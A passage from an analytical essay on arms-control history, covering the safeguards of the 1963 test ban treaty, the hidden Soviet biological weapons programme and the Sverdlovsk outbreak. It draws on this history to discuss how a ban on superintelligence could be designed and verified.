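The difficulty is deciding what a national prohibition should cover. Leahy and Alfour themselves warn that companies could reach superintelligence in existing data centres by improving their algorithms. They report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, whereas an equivalent model now costs about $73. With a further improvement of that size, a hidden project could offset a hundredfold increase in costs caused by a ban. A prohibition on only the finished superintelligence would let a company lawfully do nearly all the work that leads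 to it, but extending the prohibition to the precursors would make it the unilateral disarmament that Leahy and Alfour oppose.

They would reply that this is why they want international rules for precursors, and that a domestic ban at least stops the country's own companies from taking the last step. Waiting for enough members also keeps the first country to join from acting alone. It does less to protect members from one that later cheats, so their plan depends on verification. A country that cannot get verification must still choose between a narrow ban at home and a broader one based on trust.

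### The four safeguards of 1963

Other supporters of bans accept that a treaty may make a country careless, and try to prevent this by committing the country to specific precautions. The best-documented attempt accompanied the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed nuclear tests only underground.

American officials had in mind the recent failure of the 1958 suspension of nuclear testing. After suspending its tests, the United States dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 with a series that appeared to have been carefully prepared. The opening pages of a history by William Ogle describe the American return to testing as technically agonising and very costly. The Soviet government did not need to test in secret to gain an advantage, because it had stayed ready to resume testing and the United States had not.

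The 1963 treaty provided for no inspections, but it was easier to check than the BWC because the United States could itself detect most explosions in the places where the treaty banned them. According to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed forces) had opposed a ban on all tests unless it exempted tests too small to detect and provided for on-site verification. They dropped the demand for on-site verification when the proposal excluded underground tests.

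In August the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out these conditions for accepting the new treaty in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in an important area of nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and withdrawal must be simple. If the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it would have to bring enough advantages elsewhere to compensate.

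The chiefs concluded that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with a probable lead in very large weapons. They thought secret tests would add relatively little to Soviet strength, and worried more that the Soviet Union might suddenly renounce the treaty and begin a long series of atmospheric tests. Together with their fear of Western "euphoria", this led them to ask for four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests to improve American weapons;
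- modern nuclear laboratories, with research that would attract scientists and keep them;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union renounced the treaty;
- better means of monitoring the treaty, detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Leading senators wanted a guarantee that the government would do these things. On 10 September President Kennedy gave them his "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 report for members of Congress. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

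### How well the government kept its promises

Funding followed quickly. In October, two weeks after the treaty came into force, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, wrote to the U.S. Congress about additional funds for its weapons programme that year. The State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* gives the Defense Department's share of the spending. The ratings below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's later reports on the safeguards, as recorded in their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

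| Safeguard | Defense spending, fiscal 1964 | Proposed, fiscal 1965 | Chiefs' rating, July 1975 to September 1976 | Chiefs' rating, October 1976 to September 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground testing | $9.5m | $22.6m | Marginally adequate | Marginally adequate |
| Laboratories | $45.9m | $49.8m | Marginally adequate | Adequate |
| Readiness to resume | $88.0m | $77.4m | Adequate | Adequate |
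| Monitoring | At least $63.7m | At least $80.7m | Censored | Censored |

The lower figure for readiness in 1965 reflects a drop in construction, from $20.0 million to $4.1 million, rather than neglect. Research and development rose from $68.0 million to $73.3 million. By 1965 the United States could resume some atmospheric tests within two months of an order, and it held exercises to stay in practice.

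This lasted about four years. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) describes a decision in October 1969 to cut the readiness budget and accept slower responses, for technical reasons and because of "budget pressures". Officials halved contractor support and ended the joint exercises. They stopped maintaining the stock of rockets that collected samples after an explosion, and developed new instruments only as far as prototypes. They also disposed of construction equipment in the Pacific, which the government would have to replace before it could test there again. Planners now expected to need five or six months for the first tests of new devices, and twelve to fourteen for high-altitude tests of a missile-defence warhead.

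In January 1976 President Ford removed the word "promptly" and promised only a "basic capability" to resume. This affects how to interpret the chiefs' ratings for readiness, because most of the period they covered came after Ford had lowered the standard. In 1993 Congress prohibited any spending to maintain the capability.

The other safeguards had mixed records. Underground testing continued until 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official, said in 1971 that without underground testing the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Censors removed the chiefs' verdict on monitoring, but the chiefs' 1979 report said that current and planned work should meet the monitoring requirements in the early 1980s, so the government had apparently still not met them fifteen years after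 promising to.

Funding did not always keep skilled people. Between 1996 and 2008 Congress provided $68.9 billion to maintain the nuclear stockpile, slightly more than presidents had requested. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites findings from 1999 that the weapons laboratories were struggling to keep their best technical staff, partly because the private sector offered better careers and the future of the weapons programme was in doubt. Monitoring had similar shortages. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2004 report that the supply of trained scientists working on seismographic instruments had fallen "to nearly zero".

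### Why safeguards decay

A treaty of unlimited duration stays in force until somebody ends it, but a safeguard needs money every year and shrinks unless somebody acts to keep it. If a programme had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each annual budget intact, its chance of surviving twenty in a row would be 36 per cent. This assumes the years are independent, but the odds may get worse as more years pass without incident.

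The underground programme lasted longer than readiness for atmospheric tests, probably because it gave the armed forces better warheads and the laboratories work. Fewer groups clearly benefited from preparing for atmospheric tests that nobody expected to hold. A safeguard that serves a powerful organisation is more likely to last, but it may also work against the purpose of the ban. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, judges that the 1963 treaty helped both superpowers to develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

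Some of the decline was sensible. Underground tests had answered many of the questions that once required atmospheric ones, so in 1976 there was less reason to pay for the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. But an official who lowers the standard for a good reason can describe the change in the same words as one who lowers it to save money. According to the Congressional Research Service, people disagreed about whether the government had honoured the safeguards largely because the promises had never specified how to carry them out. A fixed budget would not solve this, because it doesn't measure what the government gets for the money.

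The Service suggests annual testimony to Congress that includes dissenting experts, an independent office to monitor the safeguards, and clear conditions for resuming tests. Barry Hannah, who had chaired a group overseeing work on a naval warhead, proposed that crews prepare a shaft every year and lower a dummy device into it. This exercise would reveal lost skills more reliably than a budget figure would.

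In 1999, senators tried to make safeguards more binding for the proposed treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Senator Biden pointed out that President Clinton could not bind his successors with a statement of policy, so the Senate made six safeguards legal conditions of ratification. One required senior officials to certify every year that the nuclear stockpile was safe and reliable. If they could not, and the president decided that tests were necessary, he would have to withdraw from the treaty. The Senate then rejected the treaty, so nobody knows whether later governments would have certified honestly.

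### What the safeguards would mean for AI

Monitoring is the easiest safeguard to apply to AI. Leahy and Alfour want governments to watch the precursors of superintelligence under strict mutual verification. The chiefs' version did not need anyone else's consent, so its closest equivalent would be a national commitment to keep enough AI specialists in the intelligence services. A government could make that commitment even if verification talks failed.

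Continued work on AI below the prohibited level would be the counterpart of underground testing. Leahy and Alfour would allow this work under international rules, partly because armed forces and scientists already depend on such systems. Countries could test bombs underground for decades without exploding one in the atmosphere, but continued work on algorithms and computing power might eventually produce the AI that the ban forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw much of that work for this reason.

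The nearest equivalent to the laboratories is a lasting commitment to fund alignment research and train people to do it. The Statement on Superintelligence depends on such research but commits nobody to pay for it. Leahy and Alfour's plan also lacks this commitment. The American experience suggests that the commitment should cover careers as well as budgets, because specialists may leave a field whose future looks doubtful even if it is still funded.

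Readiness to resume is the hardest safeguard to carry over to a ban on superintelligence. A government would keep computers, staff and partly developed systems available so that it could restart quickly if a rival cheated. In 1963 the worst result of restarting nuclear tests was more fallout and a faster arms race. If the supporters of a prohibition are right, restarting the race to superintelligence could itself cause the disaster they want to prevent. A country ready to build a superintelligence within two months could also break the ban in that time, and its rivals might respond by preparing too. The Joint Chiefs had feared the same kind of sudden move from the Soviet Union.

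A safer form of readiness would be the ability to stop a violator. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes, and say that countries have a right to defend themselves against one that pursues superintelligence. In Iklé's terms, these measures are punitive, whereas restarting one's own programme would be restorative. The risk he described is that a government will not carry them out. But they depend largely on customs officials, diplomats and armed forces that states already maintain for other purposes, so they might keep their annual funding better than the Pacific test sites did.

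## What the Soviet Union hid and what the West knew

When the Soviet government signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, its own programme was 44 years old and had been doing badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) finds no significant advances in the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology had also fallen behind because, until 1964, the state suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

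Just before the ban, the Soviet government greatly expanded a programme that many of its own officers doubted. The documents that would explain why are still secret. Historians rely mainly on scientists who talked after they defected or after the Soviet Union collapsed. None of these scientists had the clearance to follow decisions at the top, so parts of the story are inference.

### The decision of 1969 to 1971

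Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist, did the most to revive the programme. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov learned from Western contacts that Western biologists were close to altering genes directly, while Soviet laboratories lagged far behind. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biology for weapons. He modelled his memorandum on one that a physicist had sent Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons. Pasechnik did not see the memorandum himself but heard about it from friends in the Academy.

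Ovchinnikov may have cared more about laboratories than about weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured. Slides published by CISSM, the security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, name three other scientists behind the memorandum and give their motive as competition for research funds. If this is right, the expansion came partly from domestic competition for money, and nothing the Americans did or signed would have removed that motive.

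The General Staff, which planned for the Soviet armed forces, had the final say. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry. The main advocate there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a specialist in military medicine who had directed the germ-weapons work since the 1950s. He had to win over colleagues who thought it had produced nothing useful. Zilinskas believes he did so by arguing that the United States was already applying genetic engineering to weapons, since Soviet planners habitually tried to match new American military technology. American publications helped him, such as a speculative 1970 article about future biological weapons in a US Army journal. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have signalled official approval. China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops along the border in 1969, was another possible enemy.

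In 1971 the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret edict that gave military biotechnology high priority. The General Staff replaced Smirnov's directorate with the 15th Directorate to run the enlarged programme. According to CISSM, the Defence Ministry was still unenthusiastic and kept some of its older methods.

Smirnov's argument worked only if his colleagues disbelieved Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and many apparently did. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme had to attend briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was still working on biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of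 the intelligence services must have known this was false but may not have told anyone.

The British specialist Christopher Davis also stresses disbelief. He writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that the Soviet Union could not imagine the Americans would be so foolish as to abandon the weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless. The CISSM slides, citing the Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, add the more cynical explanation that some in Moscow saw the end of the American programme as a chance to get ahead.

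A general who trusted the briefings and an intelligence chief who knew they were false could have supported the same programme, but their motives matter for judging unverified bans. If suspicion drove the decision, the lack of inspections hurt both sides, because it let Soviet officials assume that the Americans were cheating. If opportunism drove it, American restraint made the weapon more attractive to Moscow, which fits Zanders's point about the advantage of being the last to hold it.

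### The American deception

American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion. It is unclear from CISSM's slides whether anyone sent a final message or what it might have said. If nobody retracted the claim, it would have stayed in Soviet files.

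Scholars disagree about how much harm the deception did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme and thought it might have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg's shorter account is more cautious, because the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they would be unlikely to record the reasoning of 1971. A better reason for doubt is that no known version of the scientists' memorandum mentions the deception and none of the former insiders who talked had heard of it, though they lacked access to intelligence at that level.

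The Soviet services also never found a place where the supposed American work was going on. At most, the deception probably helped Smirnov's side win an argument it had already begun for other reasons.

### How Biopreparat hid the work

The 1971 edict also ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for drugs and biotechnology that hid weapons work. Davis puts its founding in 1973 and 1974, perhaps because it took that long to set up and fund. In 1974 the government issued another edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new institutes a plausible civilian purpose.

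Officials concealed the purpose of each institute with layered cover stories, which they called legends. The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian research. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, so managers had something to show the neighbours. Staff who saw too much to believe this were told a "closed legend", that they were developing defences against germ attack. The treaty allowed such work, so this story would also have been hard for a foreigner to disprove. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, thirty people had that clearance.

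According to CISSM's slides, institutes used post-office box numbers instead of addresses, two KGB departments in each institute controlled its documents and communications, and Central Committee papers called the weapons "Special Problems". When the treaty came into force in 1975, *Pravda* reported this but omitted the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Scientists in the Defence Ministry's institutes knew about the treaty and heard that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them the treaty existed.

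Domaradskij scoffed that only a child could have misunderstood what the work was for. Still, a ban gives insiders a reason to expose violations, and the cover stories weakened that reason. An employee who believes he is working on vaccines has nothing to report, and one who has never read the treaty does not know that his country is breaking it.

They also limited how many people could give a foreign government an authoritative account. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height. If the proportion with the special clearance was the same everywhere as at Vector, only about 360 of them officially knew the whole purpose. At a rate of one disclosure per thousand person-years, a group that size would produce a defector about every three years, but the first senior defector came after nearly eighteen years.

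### The size of the programme and the dispute over missiles

Besides the 50,000 people in Biopreparat, Davis counts about 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's older biological facilities, which had a separate budget. He gives Biopreparat 52 sites, but these include workshops, garages, equipment makers and sites that served only as cover. Leitenberg's total is close to this but does not measure quite the same thing. He counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

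Davis estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years. That is 100 million a year, or 2,000 roubles for each of 50,000 employees, roughly the average annual Soviet wage around 1980. This would leave nothing for buildings or equipment, so either the workforce was much smaller for most of the period or the true cost was higher. Davis considers the spending large for biology but modest beside the cost of nuclear weapons. The relatively low cost made the programme easier to hide in the national budget.

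At least seven or eight of the plants were on standby. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year if ordered to do so in anticipation of a major war. Until such an order came, they did not need to do anything illegal that a satellite might photograph.

Specialists still disagree about what the Soviet program could have done in a war. According to Davis, intercontinental missiles with plague warheads, including the SS-11 and the SS-18, were available for launch even before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no SS-18 system of this kind was ever completed or tested. The CISSM slides record one relevant test of an SS-11 variant between 1974 and 1979 but no finished weapon. According to the slides, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, did not describe the SS-18 system when intelligence officers debriefed him, and the American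 agencies do not believe it existed. Davis names no source for his claim, so the case against it looks stronger.

Without missiles, the Soviet Union had to rely on aircraft, which could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg therefore thinks the weapons threatened Europe, although many of the former weapons scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed named China. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* also notes that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted entirely of older types of agent that had not been genetically modified. The Soviet Union hid the programme very successfully, but the expensive new research had added little to the stockpile. Critics of unverified bans are right about how much a state can hide, but this case gives them less evidence that the cheat gained a decisive advantage.

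### What the West knew before 1979

The White House recognised, at least on paper, that a country which gives up a weapon needs to keep watching those that might not. American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate in 1969, since released by the CIA as *Soviet Chemical and Biological Warfare Capabilities*. In November, eight days before Nixon announced the renunciation, officials drafted the *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), which would require the Director of Central Intelligence to review what the agencies knew about other countries' chemical and biological weapons and to recommend measures. The draft also told officials to consider putting more of the research into defence and guarding against "technological surprise".

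Western intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons program was poor. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who describe it as relatively thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" from 1970 to 1979, and slightly better in quantity and quality in the 1980s. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and built Biopreparat during the years when the intelligence was worst. Their assessment is provisional because the CIA and perhaps other agencies still keep an unknown number of reports secret.

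Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* describes Western analysts in the autumn of 1979 as stunned, having missed every clue that the Soviet Union was manufacturing material for biological weapons. But an American intelligence committee that looked into the matter a few months later wrote that the military compound in question had "long been suspected" of weapons research. These descriptions can both be accurate, because analysts had suspected the compound for years without learning what its staff produced.

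### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Since 1949 the Soviet military had been doing secret biological work at a compound in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. In early April 1979 maintenance workers failed to replace a filter on a vent, and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city and the villages beyond. At least 68 people died. The military did not tell the local health authorities what had happened, although doctors might have saved more lives if they had known.

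*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American reaction through 32 declassified documents. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with deaths in the thousands. On 15 October the CIA circulated an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but its analysts considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation. After more detailed reports appeared early in 1980, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and evidence that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The agencies had collected signs of an emergency at a suspected weapons site at the time, but apparently nobody understood them until a newspaper story gave analysts a reason to look.

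By March 1980 most of the agencies saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They reasoned that the accident had released more of the infectious agent than any peaceful purpose would require. The State Department accepted that biological warfare stocks were involved, but dissented because it saw too little evidence that anyone was currently producing more.

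Soviet officials blamed infected meat and at first admitted to few deaths or none. From 1986 they gave a fuller account, saying that contaminated feed had infected livestock and that black-market traders had sold the meat. They said that 79 people had fallen ill, that 64 of them had died, and that none had caught the disease by breathing it in.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, was the best-known Western scientist to find the Soviet account credible. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence in 1980, and he had good reasons to doubt it. Much of the information came second-hand from Soviet doctors. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax kills quickly, so they attributed the later deaths, which continued for nearly two months, to infected meat. Yet their sources described no intestinal anthrax, which infected meat would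 have caused. A Russian-speaking American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Meselson also distrusted the American agencies because their "Yellow Rain" charges had been discredited.

In April 1988 he brought Soviet doctors to the United States to present their account at public meetings, and called it "completely plausible". A year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

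Intelligence officials disagreed, mostly in secret. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum for the deputy director of the CIA, Einsel (1988) pointed out that by the Soviet figures nearly all the victims were adults, two-thirds were men, and no household had more than one case. Families share meat, so this pattern fitted an accident at work or outdoors much better than tainted meat. The whole Soviet Union normally recorded about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year, yet one city had supposedly had more than four times as many in six weeks. Einsel thought officials could say little in public beyond what the Defense Intelligence Agency had published in 1986. Scientists outside the government therefore had to compare a detailed Soviet account with an American one whose best evidence they could not see, a problem with secret evidence that Iklé had foreseen.

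### The field study of 1992 and 1993

The question stayed open until the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who was party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a weapons site. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. The researchers interviewed survivors and used Russian public health records, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

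The team tried to find out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. The victims should have been scattered wherever the traders' customers lived if meat was the cause, but downwind of the compound if spores had escaped from it. The team mapped the victims' homes and workplaces and compared them with weather records. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip from the compound to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, and the strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before people fell ill. Tissue samples that Russian doctors had kept from the autopsies showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

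*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, which presented these findings in *Science* in 1994, concluded that an escape of anthrax from the military site had caused the epidemic. It also explained the late deaths. Studies from the 1950s, since forgotten, indicated that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to produce symptoms. American analysts had been right that the anthrax came from the compound, but wrong to think that only infected meat could explain the later deaths. Meselson had noticed a real flaw in their account but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

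The three accounts differ as follows:

| | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Soviet doctors, 1988 | Field study, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route of infection | Breathing spores | Eating infected meat | Breathing spores |
| Deaths | Hundreds reported | 64 | 68 |
| Spores released | Up to 10 kg | None | A few milligrams to one gram |

The last row matters because the treaty permits defensive research. Suppose a government starts with the 28 per cent chance of a hidden programme from the earlier example. If an outbreak like this is twenty times as likely where such a programme exists, the chance rises to 89 per cent. But if only a tiny amount escaped, lawful vaccine research might have caused the outbreak almost as easily. If the outbreak is only three times as likely with a hidden programme, the chance rises to 54 per cent. In 1994, Meselson still thought the defensive explanation possible.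 American weapons experts ridiculed his estimate of the quantity, and Alibek said the site had made anthrax on an industrial scale.

After the accident, officials moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Russian generals later resumed their denials, and in 1998 one of them claimed, based on his own computer analysis, that the more likely cause was sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

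### What the agencies concluded in the 1980s

According to a US Army summary of October 1981, the intelligence committee considered an active programme at the Sverdlovsk site only "possible", a weaker judgement than the one made in March 1980. By the mid-1980s, however, government analysts knew more than the public debate about anthrax suggested.

The best example is the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a secret interagency memorandum. It reported that over the previous decade the Soviet Union had begun to apply genetic engineering to biological and chemical weapons. It described classified institutes across the country that would keep only small quantities of the agents. In a crisis, the institutes would supply certain civilian factories, which could switch to weapons production within days or weeks. The memorandum came four years before Pasechnik defected,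 and the arrangement it described closely resembles the system of standby plants that Leitenberg later described.

The writers admitted that they could not firmly connect known Soviet weapons tests with the new programme and did not know how it had affected military plans. They also saw that the arrangement caused trouble for the treaty, because a state could confine itself in peacetime to research and testing that might pass as defensive and still have enough for weapons within months of starting production. Better intelligence about the institutes would not necessarily have settled whether the Soviet Union was breaking the rules.

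The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public, was blunter. The agency said the Soviet Union had gone far beyond what the treaty allowed, with "no reduction" in its offensive work since 1975. This was correct but understated, since the programme had expanded enormously. The agency overstated the toll at Sverdlovsk, repeating reports of hundreds of deaths and 1,000 or more cases, many times the numbers the field study later supported. Readers who knew that some American claims were doubtful had reason to discount the true ones too.

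### Pasechnik and Alibek

In 1989 Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October. He was the first senior member of the programme to reach the West, and British and American officials questioned him for months. In the spring of 1990 the two governments privately confronted the Soviet leadership and asked it to shut the programme down.

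Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons development wrote the reply, which denied everything. Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, carried it to the foreign ministry. He recalled the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, saying he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Politburo records prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it.

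Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, months after Yeltsin had admitted the violation. His evidence therefore mattered less for proving the violation than for showing its scale. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the Soviet effort.

### Suspicion without belief

More than nine years passed between the intelligence committee's finding of March 1980 and the autumn of 1989. Part of the delay came from weak intelligence collection, because no agency had a senior source inside Biopreparat. But analysts had enough evidence to suspect a violation, and many people who heard their case did not accept it. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous". He says the government's own technical experts did not persuade their superiors until 1989–1991 that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes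 were real and important. He blames "nuclear blindness", his term for the habit of judging weapons by the size of the explosion, which did not depend on any treaty.

The argument that the treaty gave false assurance is strongest for 1972 to 1979, when intelligence was at its worst and few officials seem to have pressed for better. It is much weaker for Washington after 1980. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven formal protests about Sverdlovsk, and Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. Washington was therefore not assuming that Moscow complied, although it may still have failed to prepare for the weapons it suspected.

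## Whether the treaty caused Western defences to shrink

Washington was accusing Moscow of cheating by 1980, but Christopher Davis thinks Western governments had become complacent long before then. He writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the BWC caused them "to go to sleep" to the possibility that other countries were developing such weapons. Experts moved to other jobs or retired, intelligence desks closed and budgets shrank.

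If Davis is right about the treaty, this was false assurance in the full sense. But he gives no figures, and the two events he blames would have reduced defences in different ways. Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking anything of the Soviet Union, so the American programme could shrink without anybody trusting a Soviet promise. Only the treaty offered such a promise, so judging Davis's claim requires knowing what governments cut and when.

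### What the money had paid for

The best American figures come from a secret history of the biological programme, finished in February 1977. The US Army (2009) released a censored version after a freedom-of-information request. The history lists funding of $38 million in fiscal 1966, $31 million in fiscal 1969 and $11.8 million in fiscal 1973, which began in July 1972. Funding fell by 69 per cent over the seven years, or by about 77 per cent after adjusting for the roughly 37 per cent rise in American consumer prices.

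The earlier totals include the cost of making weapons, so these figures support Davis less than they appear to. Between 1964 and 1967 the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, produced six different biological agents, and the Army was also growing fungi to destroy crops. Ending this work would have cut spending without reducing defences such as masks and vaccines.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) divides the spending by purpose. The group was a committee of officials from several agencies, chaired by a State Department official. The table combines some of the review's lines, and its figures for testing are the group's subtotal minus the other research lines.

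| Biological programme, $ million | Fiscal 1970 | Fiscal 1971 | Fiscal 1972 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpile and production plant | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence against biological agents | 6.7 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| General investigations, mostly of enemy capabilities | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Testing | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24.9 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

The total fell by $7.4 million between 1970 and 1971. Weapons research, the stockpile and the production plant had cost $8.0 million, so ending them more than accounts for the fall. Meanwhile, spending on work labelled as defence rose by 42 per cent. The Army planned to cut it the following year but keep it 30 per cent above its 1970 level. At first, then, the renunciation moved some of the money for weapons into defence.

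The Army history does not record how much of the 1966 and 1969 totals went on defence, but the 1970 figures allow a rough estimate for 1969 if the two years were similar. In 1970 defence took 33 per cent of research money, or 63 per cent if one includes the general investigations, which studied what an enemy might do. The same shares of the $31 million total for 1969 would be about $10 million and $19 million. The history puts defensive research, development and testing at $10.2 million in fiscal 1973. After allowing for inflation of about a fifth, defence would have lost between 17 and 57 per cent of its funding in four years, while the programme as a whole lost more than two-thirds.

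### Cuts before the renunciation

Funding had been falling since the mid-1960s. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), written for the National Security Council, says that biological research funds peaked at $39 million in fiscal 1964 and that the Defense Department had since cut them to $30 million. On 4 November 1969, three weeks before Nixon's announcement, a House-Senate conference cut another $10.5 million, or about 11 per cent, from the research budget for chemical and biological agents and delivery systems.

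The US Army history attributes the decline between 1966 and 1969 to the rising cost of the Vietnam War and to growing efforts at the United Nations to reach a disarmament agreement. The war had nothing to do with trust in a treaty, but the role of the talks is less clear. If officials cut spending because they expected an agreement, the prospect of a ban was reducing the programme before anybody had agreed a text. But the history does not specify whether the cuts were to weapons or to defence, and a government that expected to give up a weapon had an obvious reason to stop spending on it.

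American defences were already poor before the treaty. In June 1966 the Army released harmless bacteria into three subway lines in Manhattan, and calculated that a real attack at a busy time would expose large numbers of people to infectious doses. Three years later the group found that no system for detecting a biological attack was "presently deployed or in prospect", and that there was no effective way to protect people in advance against a large attack or one using several agents. The group knew of no country that had solved these problems. By then the United States had been working on biological warfare for 27 years, with no ban on possessing the weapons.

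### The debate of November 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the whole subject in the spring of 1969. The group's report set out the choices for a meeting of the National Security Council on 18 November.

It gave arguments for and against keeping lethal biological weapons. In favour, it said that they might help deter others from using theirs, that the United States could not rebuild a production capability within the warning time it was likely to have, and that keeping one cost very little. Against, it said that nobody could be certain how far the effects of an attack would spread, that the weapons seemed unnecessary for deterring a large biological attack, and that owning them limited what American negotiators could offer in arms control talks.

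The second of these objections reflected trust in nuclear weapons. In 1970, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group described NATO's strategy as relying mainly on conventional and nuclear forces to deter a biological attack. According to the Army history, the main reason for rejecting biological weapons was the lack of assured control. Neither reason depended on trusting the Soviet Union to keep a promise.

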